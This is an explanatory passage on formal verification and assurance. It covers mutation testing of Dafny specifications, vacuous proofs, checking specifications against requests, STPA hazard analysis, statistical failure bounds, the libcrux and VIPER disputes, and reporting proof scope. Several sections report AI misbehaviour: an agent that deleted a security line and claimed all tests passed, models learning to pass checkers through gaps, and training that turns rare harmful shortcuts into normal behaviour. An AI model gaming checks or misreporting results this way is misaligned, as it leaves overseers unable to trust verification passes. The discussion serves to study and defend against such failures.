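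Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) built *MutDafny*, a tool that makes 40 kinds of change to Dafny programs. They took 30 from tools for other programming languages and derived the other 10 from mistakes that programmers had fixed in public Dafny projects, such as using the wrong variable. None of the 40 adds a print statement. The tool produced 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, and the programs' specifications had an average mutation score of 82%.

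In all, 30,459 mutants survived. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of them by hand, from 24 files, and found five weak specifications. One was for a method that collects the elements two arrays have in common. It required everything in the result to be in both arrays, but didn't require every common element to be in the result. When the tool deleted the lines that add elements, the method always returned an empty list, and Dafny accepted it. Another method inserts a value into a search tree. Its specification required the output to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that did nothing would pass.

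Other researchers had already noticed three of the five weak specifications, which suggests that careful readers can find such weaknesses without a tool. Still, all five programs had passed verification, even though each specification omitted something central to the method's purpose.

### Mutants that mislead

One person spent eight hours checking those 284 survivors. Only 77 pointed to a weak specification. Another 157 were *equivalent mutants*, which behave exactly like the original program, and the team could not classify the other 50. At the same speed, checking all 11,035 survivors in methods with postconditions would take about 310 hours.

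Max also has an equivalent mutant. Changing `a >= b` to `a > b` makes the method take the other branch when the doses are equal, but it still returns the same number. Any correct specification must accept this mutant, so even a perfect one can score below 100%. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant.

The opposite error occurs when a checker rejects a mutant for reasons unrelated to the specification's strength. For example, a small change to a loop may leave the results the same but make the programmer's loop invariant false, so the proof fails. In *DSpec2Test*, Pinto, Faria and colleagues (2026) collected 170 mutants that had failed verification and found that at least 17 behaved just like the original when run. Counting such mutants as kills makes a specification look stronger than it is.

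Both errors appear in an example from *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026). *Spec-Harness* tested a Java method that swaps the case of a letter, using 33 mutants. An exact specification scored 0.94 because two mutants were equivalent to the original. An empty specification scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove some of the mutants safe. Scores for this method therefore range from 0.09 to 0.94, and a developer who didn't know that would misread them.

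One way around this is to alter the *outputs* instead of the program. For Max, the tester would take the inputs 40 and 50 and check whether the specification permits results such as 90, 51 and 40. This avoids altering a loop and breaking its proof. Misu and colleagues' tool works this way, and *SpecRL* uses the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects as a reward for training models to write specifications.

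Misu and colleagues also test preconditions. A precondition that is too strict excludes valid inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to them. For example, the model-written specification for the case-swapping method ruled out the character "+", which the method handles correctly. Its postcondition was also too weak, so the specification needed both a looser precondition and a stronger postcondition. A single mutation score can't show that it needed both.

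Of 14,936 automatically written Java specifications that verified, 22.7% had no postcondition, and only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

### Omissions and deliberate freedom

A good specification often leaves choices open on purpose, such as which sorting algorithm to use, so a mutant that isn't equivalent to the original can survive without indicating a mistake. In *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Ji (2023) uses the project's ordinary tests to separate omissions from deliberate freedom. If a mutant verifies but fails a test, the specification leaves out something the test's writer wanted. If it also passes the tests, a person has to decide whether the specification left that choice open on purpose.

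Ji first applied this method to the Diem Payment Network, a payment system with an unusually thorough specification. The tool found 404 places to alter the code, and 16 of the altered versions, called mutants, still passed verification. Thirteen of them exposed real omissions in the specification and led to fixes. The tests identified eight of these omissions, and Ji found the other five by hand. Of the remaining three mutants, one was equivalent to the original code and two changed behavior the specification deliberately left open.

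The most alarming omission concerned a number in each account that must increase by 1 after every transaction so that an attacker cannot resubmit an old payment. When Ji's tool changed the 1 to a 0, the program still passed verification.

The second project was s2n, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. It had 6,772 places to alter, too many to try every combination, so the tool searched selectively. It kept mutants that produced fewer proof errors or previously unseen ones, and altered those further. After 72 hours, the tool had found 348 survivors. Ji examined 22 and confirmed that 21 exposed gaps. That proportion probably doesn't hold for the rest, because Ji gave priority to mutants that failed tests.

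One mutant of s2n could crash by dereferencing a null pointer, yet it passed both the proofs and the tests. Tests can expose an omission only if somebody wrote a test for the missing behavior, so this method is weakest for hazards the whole project overlooked.

### Vacuous proofs and unused code

A proof can be *vacuous*, meaning that it succeeds without depending on the program at all. If Max has the precondition that *a* > *b* and *b* > *a*, no inputs satisfy it, so any postcondition holds trivially, even 2 = 3. A simple check is to insert "assert false" at the start of the method. The checker should reject it, and if it doesn't, the assumptions contradict each other.

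Checking whether "assert false" fails misses some vacuous properties, such as Moon and Varshney's rule about an empty list of tool calls. That rule's assumptions were consistent, so the assertion would have failed as it should.

A more informative method examines which parts of the program a proof uses. To prove a postcondition, an automatic solver typically assumes that the postcondition is false, adds the facts it has about the program, and derives a contradiction. Many solvers can then list the facts they used, called an *unsatisfiable core*. A line of code is *uncovered* if it contributes nothing to the core, which means a programmer could change it arbitrarily and the proof would still work. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (2016) proposed measuring a specification's completeness from proofs in this way, and predicted that it would take much less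 computation than mutation.

Suppose Max also returned a count of the doses above a warning level, and the specification didn't mention the count. The line that computes it would be uncovered, and the programmer would see from this that any count would pass.

*ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) presents a coverage tool for Dafny. The tool separates code that helps to prove a postcondition from code that only supports side checks, such as whether an array index is in range. In a test on 252 programs whose specifications people had already graded, it gave no false alarms on the 184 with strong postconditions but caught only 13 of the 34 with inadequate ones.

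Max shows why coverage misses so many weak specifications. The solver needs both assignments and the condition `a >= b` to prove the weak postcondition, so every line is covered, even though the specification would also accept a program that returns the sum. Coverage can therefore find code that a specification ignores entirely, but mutation can also find code that it constrains too loosely. Mutation is slow, however, and MutDafny took an average of 22 minutes per program.

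### Comparing a specification with the request

Neither mutation nor coverage will reveal that a program is wrong if its specification accurately describes what the program does. Language models often write such specifications when they can see the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with an incorrect program. Only about a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax matched the requirement.

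People also write specifications that fail to capture the intended task. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of one benchmark for verified code read its specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the original task.

A language model can look for such mismatches, but the user still makes the final decision. The obvious check is to show the model the request and the specification and ask whether they agree. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a model that did this accepted 49 of 191 specifications that had failed at least one concrete test. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), which studies formal statements of mathematics, is stricter and requires two different models to each give a translation at least 9 out of 10.

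Amster and colleagues suspect that a model that has read the request is biased toward finding that the specification matches it. Their tool therefore uses two models. One translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and the other compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the translation described an array with everything except the *last* element, which made the mistake easy to see.

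They tested this on 362 pairs of requests and Dafny specifications. In 182 of the pairs, the specification verified but didn't match the request. A single model scored 84.0% and the two-step method 93.1%, where the score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs caught. Some of the gain came from better instructions, since the single model reached 88.9% when it got the same list of harmless rewordings and common errors. In a related version of the experiment, the strongest model gained almost nothing from the extra step, so better models may make it unnecessary.

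*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) goes further and tries to *prove* that a coding task's description contradicts its tests. Such a contradiction can be dangerous. In one case with a corrupted test, an agent deleted the line that resets a user's session identifier, a security defense the task had explicitly asked for. The agent then reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard uses three agents. The first writes a Lean specification from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests. The second translates the tests into Lean, and the third connects the two. Lean's kernel then checks a proof of

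> there is no program *f* such that *f* satisfies both the specification and the tests

Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 real coding tasks so that they contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that took a majority vote of five model verdicts, using GPT-5.6 Sol for both:

| | SpecGuard | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Found the conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
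| Wrongly reported no conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Reported a conflict in an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With this model, SpecGuard found no more conflicts than the judge did. Its advantage is that when it missed a conflict, it usually returned "inconclusive", whereas the judge wrongly reported that there was none. SpecGuard also proved most of the conflicts it found, giving proofs in 51.1% of all tasks. With Claude Fable 5, it found 72.8% of the conflicts but proved no more of them. Of 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, it found nine and proved eight.

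The proof is about the Lean versions, so it applies to the originals only if the translations are faithful. The team audited 60 translations and found that 52 were faithful, two were weak and six were spurious. Anyone who relies on one of these proofs still has to read the specification.

Comparisons like these work better for finding wrong properties than missing ones, because only a wrong property creates a contradiction. If the description, the tests and the specification all omit what Max writes to its log, comparing them reveals no conflict.

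### Hazards that nobody has listed

A mutation score has a known denominator, the number of usable mutants. But nobody can calculate what share of all hazards a specification covers, because nobody knows how many hazards there are.

Safety engineers use structured hazard analysis to generate a list of hazards by asking the same questions about every part of a system. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a patient. They then draw a diagram of what controls what. For each control action, they ask whether it could cause harm if it (1) doesn't happen, (2) does happen, (3) comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or (4) stops too soon or goes on too long.

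Suppose Max sets the dose for a pump. The control action is "deliver this dose", and the questions might produce this list:

| Hazard | Does a proof of the stronger specification cover it? |
|---|---|
| The calculation never finishes, so the patient gets no drug | Yes |
| The pump delivers the sum of the two doses | Yes |
| The pump delivers the right dose to the wrong patient | No |
| The dose arrives too late because the calculation is slow | No |
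| The pump keeps running after the full dose | No |

The proof covers two of the five hazards on the list. The list also includes the running time, which no mutation operator had revealed as a hazard, so someone can now decide to deal with it. The best remedy may be outside the program, such as an alarm on the pump.

But the log is still missing, because it can't injure the patient and injury was the only loss the analysts started from. If they add "someone learns a patient's medical details", the same kind of questioning should lead them to the log. A hazard analysis can be no more complete than its list of losses and its diagram of the system. The fraction is also somewhat arbitrary, since an analyst could split one hazard into three or count a fatal error and a minor delay as one hazard each.

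The analysts next have to trace what could cause each hazard, and they often find coverage gaps in the process. For instance, a drug could reach the wrong patient because two records have the same name, which suggests a property for the software that looks up records.

### Two estimates from testing

Testing can also give evidence about hazards that aren't on any list, as long as someone would recognize the harm when it happened. Testers can make simple, useful estimates of the overall failure rate and the chance of meeting a new kind of failure.

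Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes the probability 5%:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

This rule gave the bound of 0.3% on the robot's risk of falling off a ramp after 1,000 safe crossings.

The rule shows how little testing can establish about very rare failures. Ji quotes a NASA standard for ultra-reliable safety, which is a failure probability below 10^−7 per hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A proof has no such limit for the properties it covers, which is a good reason to use one.

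The rule assumes independent trials. If a tester runs ten tasks 100 times each, and the outcome depends only on the task, there are effectively ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The trials must also come from the same distribution as real use. The millions of fuzzing runs on lean-zip don't give this kind of bound, because the fuzzers were designed to produce unusual inputs.

The second estimate comes from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose each trial shows at most one kind of failure. Then:

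> chance that the next trial shows a new kind of failure ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / *n*

To see why, pick one of the *n* trials at random and imagine that it came last. It would have shown a new kind of failure only if that kind appears in no other trial. The chance of picking such a trial is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips. It scratches the floor on 12 of them and bumps into a door on five. It spills a drink, floods a sink, runs over a cable and blocks a fire exit once each. Because four kinds of failure occurred exactly once, the chance that the next trip causes a new kind of failure is about 0.4%. Frequent failures, such as the scratches, add to the overall failure rate but are no evidence about what else might happen.

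This estimate needs the same assumptions as the first and also depends on how the tester sorts failures into kinds. If the drink and the sink both count as "spills", that kind has occurred twice, which leaves two kinds that occurred once, and the estimate falls to 0.2%. With counts this small, chance could also easily have produced two or seven kinds that occurred once instead of four. If the trials show no failures, the estimate is zero, which is too optimistic, and 3/*n* is the better guide.

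Neither number measures severity, so the next new kind of failure could be as minor as a spilled drink or as serious as a fire. Both numbers also exclude harm that nobody notices.

### When the agent trains against the check

Both estimates describe the agent that produced the trials. If a developer then optimizes that agent against the check, the distribution of its behavior changes, and the estimates may no longer apply.

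Suppose the robot has learned a shortcut that does harm nobody has written down. The check permits it, and the robot takes it once in 10,000 trips. In 1,000 test trips, there is a 90% chance that the robot never takes the shortcut. If it doesn't, and there are no other failures, the tester correctly concludes that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

The developer now trains the robot further, and the shortcut earns 1 more point than the safe route. In the kind of training that penalizes changes from the original behavior, with a penalty of strength β, the odds of taking the shortcut are multiplied by e^(1/β):

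| | Odds multiplied by | Trips that use the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | | 0.01% |
| β = 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| No penalty | No limit | Nearly 100% |

The tester's bound was correct for the robot at the time. But a failure too rare to show up in testing can become the robot's normal behavior after training if it passes the check and earns more reward. The second estimate fails for the same reason. Even if an unseen kind of failure was very unlikely before training, it can become likely afterwards.

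Part of the first estimate still holds if the developer can limit how much training changes the agent's behavior. If no behavior becomes more than *k* times as likely as before, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of *k*, so the bound becomes 3*k*/*n*. With 1,000 clean trials and *k* = 10, the bound is 3%. Once *k* exceeds about 333, the bound is over 100% and useless. In the example with β = 0.1, the shortcut became nearly 6,900 times as likely.

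A mutation score has the same weakness if a model trains on it or uses it as feedback, because the model can learn to reject those particular mutants and little else. When Misu and colleagues gave their scores to coding agents as feedback, they guarded against this by measuring the final specifications on tests the agents had never seen. The agents still wrote adequate specifications for more tasks than before.

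The remedy for an agent is similar. The developer should run new trials after training has finished and not use the results to choose the agent. Choosing an agent by its test results can bias the estimate of its failure rate even without more training. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and tests each one 1,000 times. Any one version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. If the developer releases that version and reports with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%, the stated confidence is wrong. The developer needs to test the chosen version another 1,000 times.

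## Reporting a partial verification

A developer who knows exactly what a proof covers still has to explain its scope to people who will never read it. A public dispute over cryptographic software in 2026 was largely about whether anyone had done this properly.

### The libcrux dispute

Cryspen develops libcrux and hpke-rs, cryptographic libraries that supply code to projects at Google and to the messaging app Signal. Cryspen presented the code as formally verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Nadim Kobeissi (2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in the libraries, nine in code without proofs and four in the formal specifications and proofs.

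Some of the nine were serious. One caused decryption failures in Signal because the code ordered bytes differently on different processors. In another, hpke-rs used a 32-bit counter to give each message a fresh number, called a nonce. After about 4.3 billion messages the counter returned to zero and the nonces repeated, which can let an attacker forge messages. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, also found that hpke-rs left out a check that the published standard explicitly requires and that took only a single comparison to add.

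The four errors on the verified side are more surprising. ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. It compresses numbers from 0 to 3328 into *d* bits and later expands them. The standard's rule for expanding *y* is

> (3329 · *y* + 2^(*d* − 1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down

Adding half the divisor first makes the result round to the nearest whole number. According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), the formal specification added 1664 instead, the right constant for compression. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 and the standard gives 0. (Symbolic Software adds that the two disagree on every input. That is true for *d* up to 10, but with *d* = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.)

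libcrux's Rust code used the correct rule. It therefore didn't satisfy the specification, and a working checker would have rejected any proof that it did. The mistake lasted from August 2024 because the project's build settings *admitted* the proof, which means that the tool accepted it without checking it. The project's status page still had a "yes" for that module's correctness. Similar settings hid a false lemma, according to which 12-bit numbers fit in a single bit.

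*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Karthikeyan Bhargavan, 2026) gives the developers' account of libcrux, which contains both verified and unverified code. The guarantee covers only the verified modules and depends on the Rust compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. Cryspen doesn't prove that the compiled program resists timing attacks. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

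He also described an older library, HACL\*, whose developers generated 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines of verified source and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. Over nine years, most of the bugs users found were in places like that C code. The developers twice found mistakes in the specifications.

Kobeissi's findings show that the libraries had real defects and that the status page was wrong about some proofs, but not that libcrux's verified ML-KEM code computed wrong answers. In all three ML-KEM cases, the error was in a specification or a lemma, and the Rust code was right. Independent testing in bshastry's *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* also found no disagreement between libcrux and four other ML-KEM libraries in about 181 million calls.

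Bhargavan's statement about bugs is defensible if "verified code" means only the Rust program, but wrong if the term includes the specifications and proofs, as most users would probably assume. His experience with HACL\* is good evidence that proofs remove many bugs, but it can't show that a particular proof in libcrux ever ran. He wrote that every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it. The build settings that Symbolic Software quotes are better evidence on this point. They skip slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned those modules back on.

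The split between nine and four doesn't measure how much safer verified code is. That would require knowing how much code of each kind there was and how hard Kobeissi searched it.

### Five ways the boundary fails

Kobeissi calls the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that users must trust without them the *verification boundary*. He sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes:

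| Where the failure occurs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Platform-specific instructions | Some processors behave differently from the model in the proof |
| Code that calls verified functions | It omits a required check or handles an error badly |
| A consistent but incomplete specification | It lacks a constraint that real uses need, such as a rule that makes signatures unique |
| Code that joins verified functions together | It runs steps in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable |
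| The specification or proof itself | It contains an error, which can survive if nobody runs the checker |

An error in the specification or proof damages a claim of verification most, because users can't rely even on the properties the developers say they proved. In the other cases, the proofs may be sound.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. But according to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says that its proofs cover only parts of the library, reruns them automatically whenever the code changes, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. The comparison is good evidence that a company can report a partial verification clearly, but not that Amazon's library has fewer bugs.

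### VIPER

A similar dispute had led to a lawsuit 35 years earlier. In the 1980s three researchers at the UK Ministry of Defence designed VIPER, a simple microprocessor for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. They described it at four levels, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates, and aimed to prove that each lower level correctly implemented the one above. VIPER was soon advertised as having a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it."

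Cohn, who had done the machine-checked proofs, disagreed. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she explained that she had finished only the proof linking the top two levels. Both levels contained the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover VIPER's arithmetic. The top level also left out what happens when an operator resets the chip or when memory fails to respond, so no proof against that level could show that VIPER handles those events properly.

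Cohn added that nobody can prove anything about a physical chip or a designer's intention, only about formal descriptions of them. She had found errors in two of VIPER's descriptions, but the chips did not contain those errors.

Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the work for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* and concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified." At the lowest level of the verification, the designers had simulated more than 6,000 input patterns but had not proved that these covered every case. In a foreword to the review, VIPER's project leader accepted that the proof was incomplete, but said that informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips made him confident in the design.

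His confidence may well have been justified. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, his essays on technical change, reports that nobody had found a bug in the chips. But Charter Technologies, a firm that sold VIPER's software tools, sued the ministry in January 1991 for misrepresenting the design as proved. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court. Windley (1990), in *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, passed on a news report that an Australian company using VIPER to control railway crossings had already threatened to sue.

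A railway engineer needs to know which links in a verification a machine checked, which ones people argued informally and which ones they only simulated. Some of VIPER's defenders reasonably argued that "proof" shouldn't mean only fully formal proof, since most published mathematics isn't fully formal, but the engineer needs this information however the word is defined.

### Assurance cases

Engineers in safety-critical industries already organize this kind of information in an *assurance case*, which sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it and the evidence behind each step. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will cause certain harms very rarely or never. A good case also records *defeaters*, which are specific doubts that would undermine the argument if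 true.

Suppose a company claims that its warehouse robot won't drive into people. It argues that a shield stops the robot in time if the brakes are strong enough and the scanner detects everyone nearby. The evidence is a proof about the shield, tests of the brakes and trials of the scanner. One defeater is that the scanner might miss someone lying on the floor. The company can test for that, change the robot, narrow the claim to people who are standing, or openly accept the risk, but it can't honestly leave the doubt out.

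The proof supports one step of this argument. If it shows that a collision is impossible while every assumption holds, then a collision requires at least one assumption to fail, so

> chance of a collision ≤ the sum of the chances that each assumption fails

Suppose the brakes are too weak on at most 1 trip in 10,000 and the scanner misses someone on at most 1 in 1,000. If nothing else can go wrong, the chance of a collision is at most 11 in 10,000 per trip. Nearly all of that comes from the scanner, so a better scanner would lower the figure, while a stronger proof about the shield would not.

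The sum covers only the harm named in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that serious accidents often happen while every component meets its requirements, because engineers drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. They cite a hazard analysis of a prescription-monitoring system that found previously unrecognized social and technical hazards. A proof can't establish where the boundary should be, so the report has to include where the developers drew it.

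### What a report needs

A reader needs to know the artifact, the specification, the environment model and the trusted base to understand what a checker's verdict means, so most of a report describes them.

The report should give the exact property that was proved, in both plain language and formal notation. "Memory-safe" and "computes the function the standard specifies" are different results, and users of a cryptographic library may need both. The report should also identify the artifact by version, preferably with a hash of the file, and list the parts that have no proof.

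The report should state any numbers in the environment model, such as the weakest braking that the proof allows for. Cohn observed that assumptions like these are explicit in a formal theorem but are easily left out of advertising and other informal summaries.

The trusted base includes any translator between the program and the checker. Kobeissi (2026) found in *Verification Facade* that the tool Cryspen uses to translate Rust can produce a formal description that differs from the program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* accepts, however, that the tool works as claimed on simple, precisely specified functions. The report should also give the date of the checker's last complete run and list every proof it admitted.

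The report also has to list the hazards that the developers considered but didn't check, because the most dangerous hazard could be among them. It should include whatever evidence they have about each one, such as mutation scores and statistical bounds from testing. If nobody has tested a hazard, the developers should mark it as untested, because readers could mistake a blank entry for a sign that testing found no problems.

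Readers also need to know what would void the result. A new version of the program would, but so can a discovery, even if nobody changes anything. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of the seL4 kernel. Researchers proved that seL4 let information flow only as its policy allowed, but five years later the discovery of Spectre, a flaw in processors, undermined that guarantee.

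The audit Kobeissi recommends is a practical way to test such a report. The auditor finds the code that the proofs exclude, compares the specification with the published standard, checks that the solver receives the proof obligations, and compares the public claims with the build settings. For libcrux, the last step alone would have exposed the contradiction between the status page and the build.

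### Whether the artifact trained against the checker

The report should also state whether the developers used this checker to train or select the artifact, because that affects what a reader can infer from a pass beyond what was proved. The proof itself is equally valid whoever or whatever wrote the program.

People usually take a pass as a sign of good work in general. That is often sensible, because a programmer who can prove a difficult property has probably been careful about other things too. But a model that trains on the verdict can learn to pass without that care, like Tan's model that returned zero. Take these invented figures for a program generator:

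| | Before training on the checker | After training on the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that do what people intended | 30% | 35% |
| Programs that pass only because of a gap | 3% | 60% |
| Programs that fail | 67% | 5% |
| Share of passing programs that do what people intended | 91% | 37% |

Before training, a program that passed the checker was probably right. After training, a passing program is probably wrong, even though the generator has become slightly better at what people wanted and every pass is still a valid proof.

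Selection can have a similar effect. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 0.1% chance of being right and a 1% chance of being wrong but passing through a gap in the checker. After 300 independent attempts, there is a 96% chance that at least one has passed. But there is only a 9% chance that the first one to pass is right, the same as if the very first attempt had passed. The number of attempts matters because readers can use it to estimate how often the generator passes, and a low pass rate is a reason to suspect a gap. A developer who picks the fastest of several passing programs adds a bias towards programs that save time by exploiting a gap.

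How much this matters depends on the specification. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* distinguishes simple functions, where a formula can capture everything people want, from fuzzy subjects such as human values, where optimization would exploit whatever the formula missed. If a specification for sorting a list omits only speed and side effects, and the user doesn't care about those, it makes little difference how the program was produced. The specification for a robot's collision shield covers much less of what people want from the robot.

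### A report for a warehouse robot

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* shows what a proof about a learning robot can rest on. In this paper, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) pair a neural network, which they don't verify, with a simple backup controller, which they do. The designer supplies a list of unsafe states and a worst-case model, which gives every state that could follow each action. The verifier then looks for a set of states that

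- includes every starting state
- includes no unsafe state
- the backup controller can never leave, even in the worst case.

The network's action goes ahead only if every state that could follow is in this set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The guarantee covers all of training, but only for harms on the list of unsafe states, and only if the real world stays within the worst-case model. Anderson and colleagues also update the shield as the network learns, so a report on such a system has to identify which version of the shield it describes.

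Now imagine a warehouse robot called the Tarn 3 with a fixed shield of this general kind. It travels at up to 1 m/s, reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² or more. It therefore moves at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m before stopping, which takes up to 1.2 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.8 m in that time, so at full speed the shield has to start braking when the person is 2.5 m away. The company's report might begin like this:

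> On a dry floor and with a load of up to 50 kg, the Tarn 3 stops before it touches any person or object its scanner detects. The proof does not cover falling loads or objects less than 15 cm tall, and our tests found problems with both.

The details follow:

| Item | Tarn 3 |
|---|---|
| Property | The robot is stationary before the gap between it and any detected object closes |
| Artifact | Shield version 2.1, with the file's fingerprint. Version 7 of the navigation network has no proof |
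| Environment model | The speed, reaction time and braking given above. Nothing approaches faster than 1.5 m/s. The scanner detects everything at least 15 cm tall within 4 m |
| Trusted base | The scanner's software, the motor controller, the compiler and the checker. The last complete run was on November 3, with no admitted proofs |
| Evidence for the model | The weakest braking in 200 test stops was 1.2 m/s². The scanner detected a person in all 3,000 independent trials, so it misses at most 0.1% under those conditions, with 95% confidence |
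| Hazards considered but not checked | Falling loads, objects less than 15 cm tall and blocked fire exits |
| Evidence on those hazards | Loads fell on 4 of 2,000 trips before training and 18 of 2,000 after. The scanner missed a 10 cm box in 14 of 50 tests. Nobody has tested for blocked exits |
| Training and selection | The network trained behind this shield, with a reward for fast delivery and no penalty for dropped loads. We chose the fastest of 12 versions, then ran new tests. With the shield off in simulation, it hit something on 31% of trips |
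| What voids the result | A wet floor, a load over 50 kg, faster traffic, or a change to the brakes, scanner or shield |

Suppose a manager is thinking of using the robot in aisles where forklifts travel at 3 m/s. In the 1.2 seconds that the robot may need to stop, a forklift covers 3.6 m, so the shield would have to start braking at 4.3 m, which is beyond the scanner's 4 m range. The manager can work this out from the report and keep the robot away from the forklifts.

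If the company had put only a "verified safe" label on the robot, the manager would have had no reason to do the calculation. The label would also imply that a proof about collisions covered every hazard, including falling loads, which became more than four times as common after training. The 31% figure matters to anyone tempted to switch off the shield to clear a jam. If the company wants a short label, "verified to stop for detected objects" would be accurate as long as the conditions are listed with it.

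### Two objections

Critics can reasonably object that nobody reads long scope statements, and VIPER's history supports the objection. Writing down the limits of a proof doesn't help people who never receive them. Cohn delivered her report to the ministry's researchers in May 1988, but Charter said it didn't see her findings until the middle of 1989, more than a year after it began selling the technology.

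The Tarn 3's report starts with the exclusions most likely to hurt someone. The company can also have the robot enforce some of the conditions by weighing each load, refusing anything over 50 kg, and, at startup, comparing the shield's fingerprint with the one in the report. If the robot can't detect a wet floor, a person has to, so the dry-floor condition belongs in the opening summary and on a sign by the loading bay.

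Red Sky Alliance recommends machine-readable lists of the modules, properties and platforms with completed proofs. A build system could use such a list to reject a library whose proofs hadn't run. The developers should generate the list from the checker's own output, because a list updated by hand can stop matching the build settings.

A list of gaps will sometimes help attackers too, but they can often find the gaps themselves. The AI agent that found the flaw in lean-zip's archive parser didn't know that any of the code had proofs, let alone where they stopped. Kobeissi's audit needs only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools. For open-source software, hiding the gaps mostly keeps users from knowing where to add tests or other protection.

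Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of an attack that still works. A developer can publish the scope of a proof immediately and withhold those details until a fix is ready. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of a security advisory from libcrux's developers, lists several defects with their fixes and credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them. The Tarn 3's maker could tell everyone that the scanner misses low objects, since warehouse staff need to know that to keep the aisles clear. If it discovered a clothing pattern that hid people from the scanner, it should warn its customers at once and take the affected robots out of service, but it could withhold the pattern until it had fixed the scanner.
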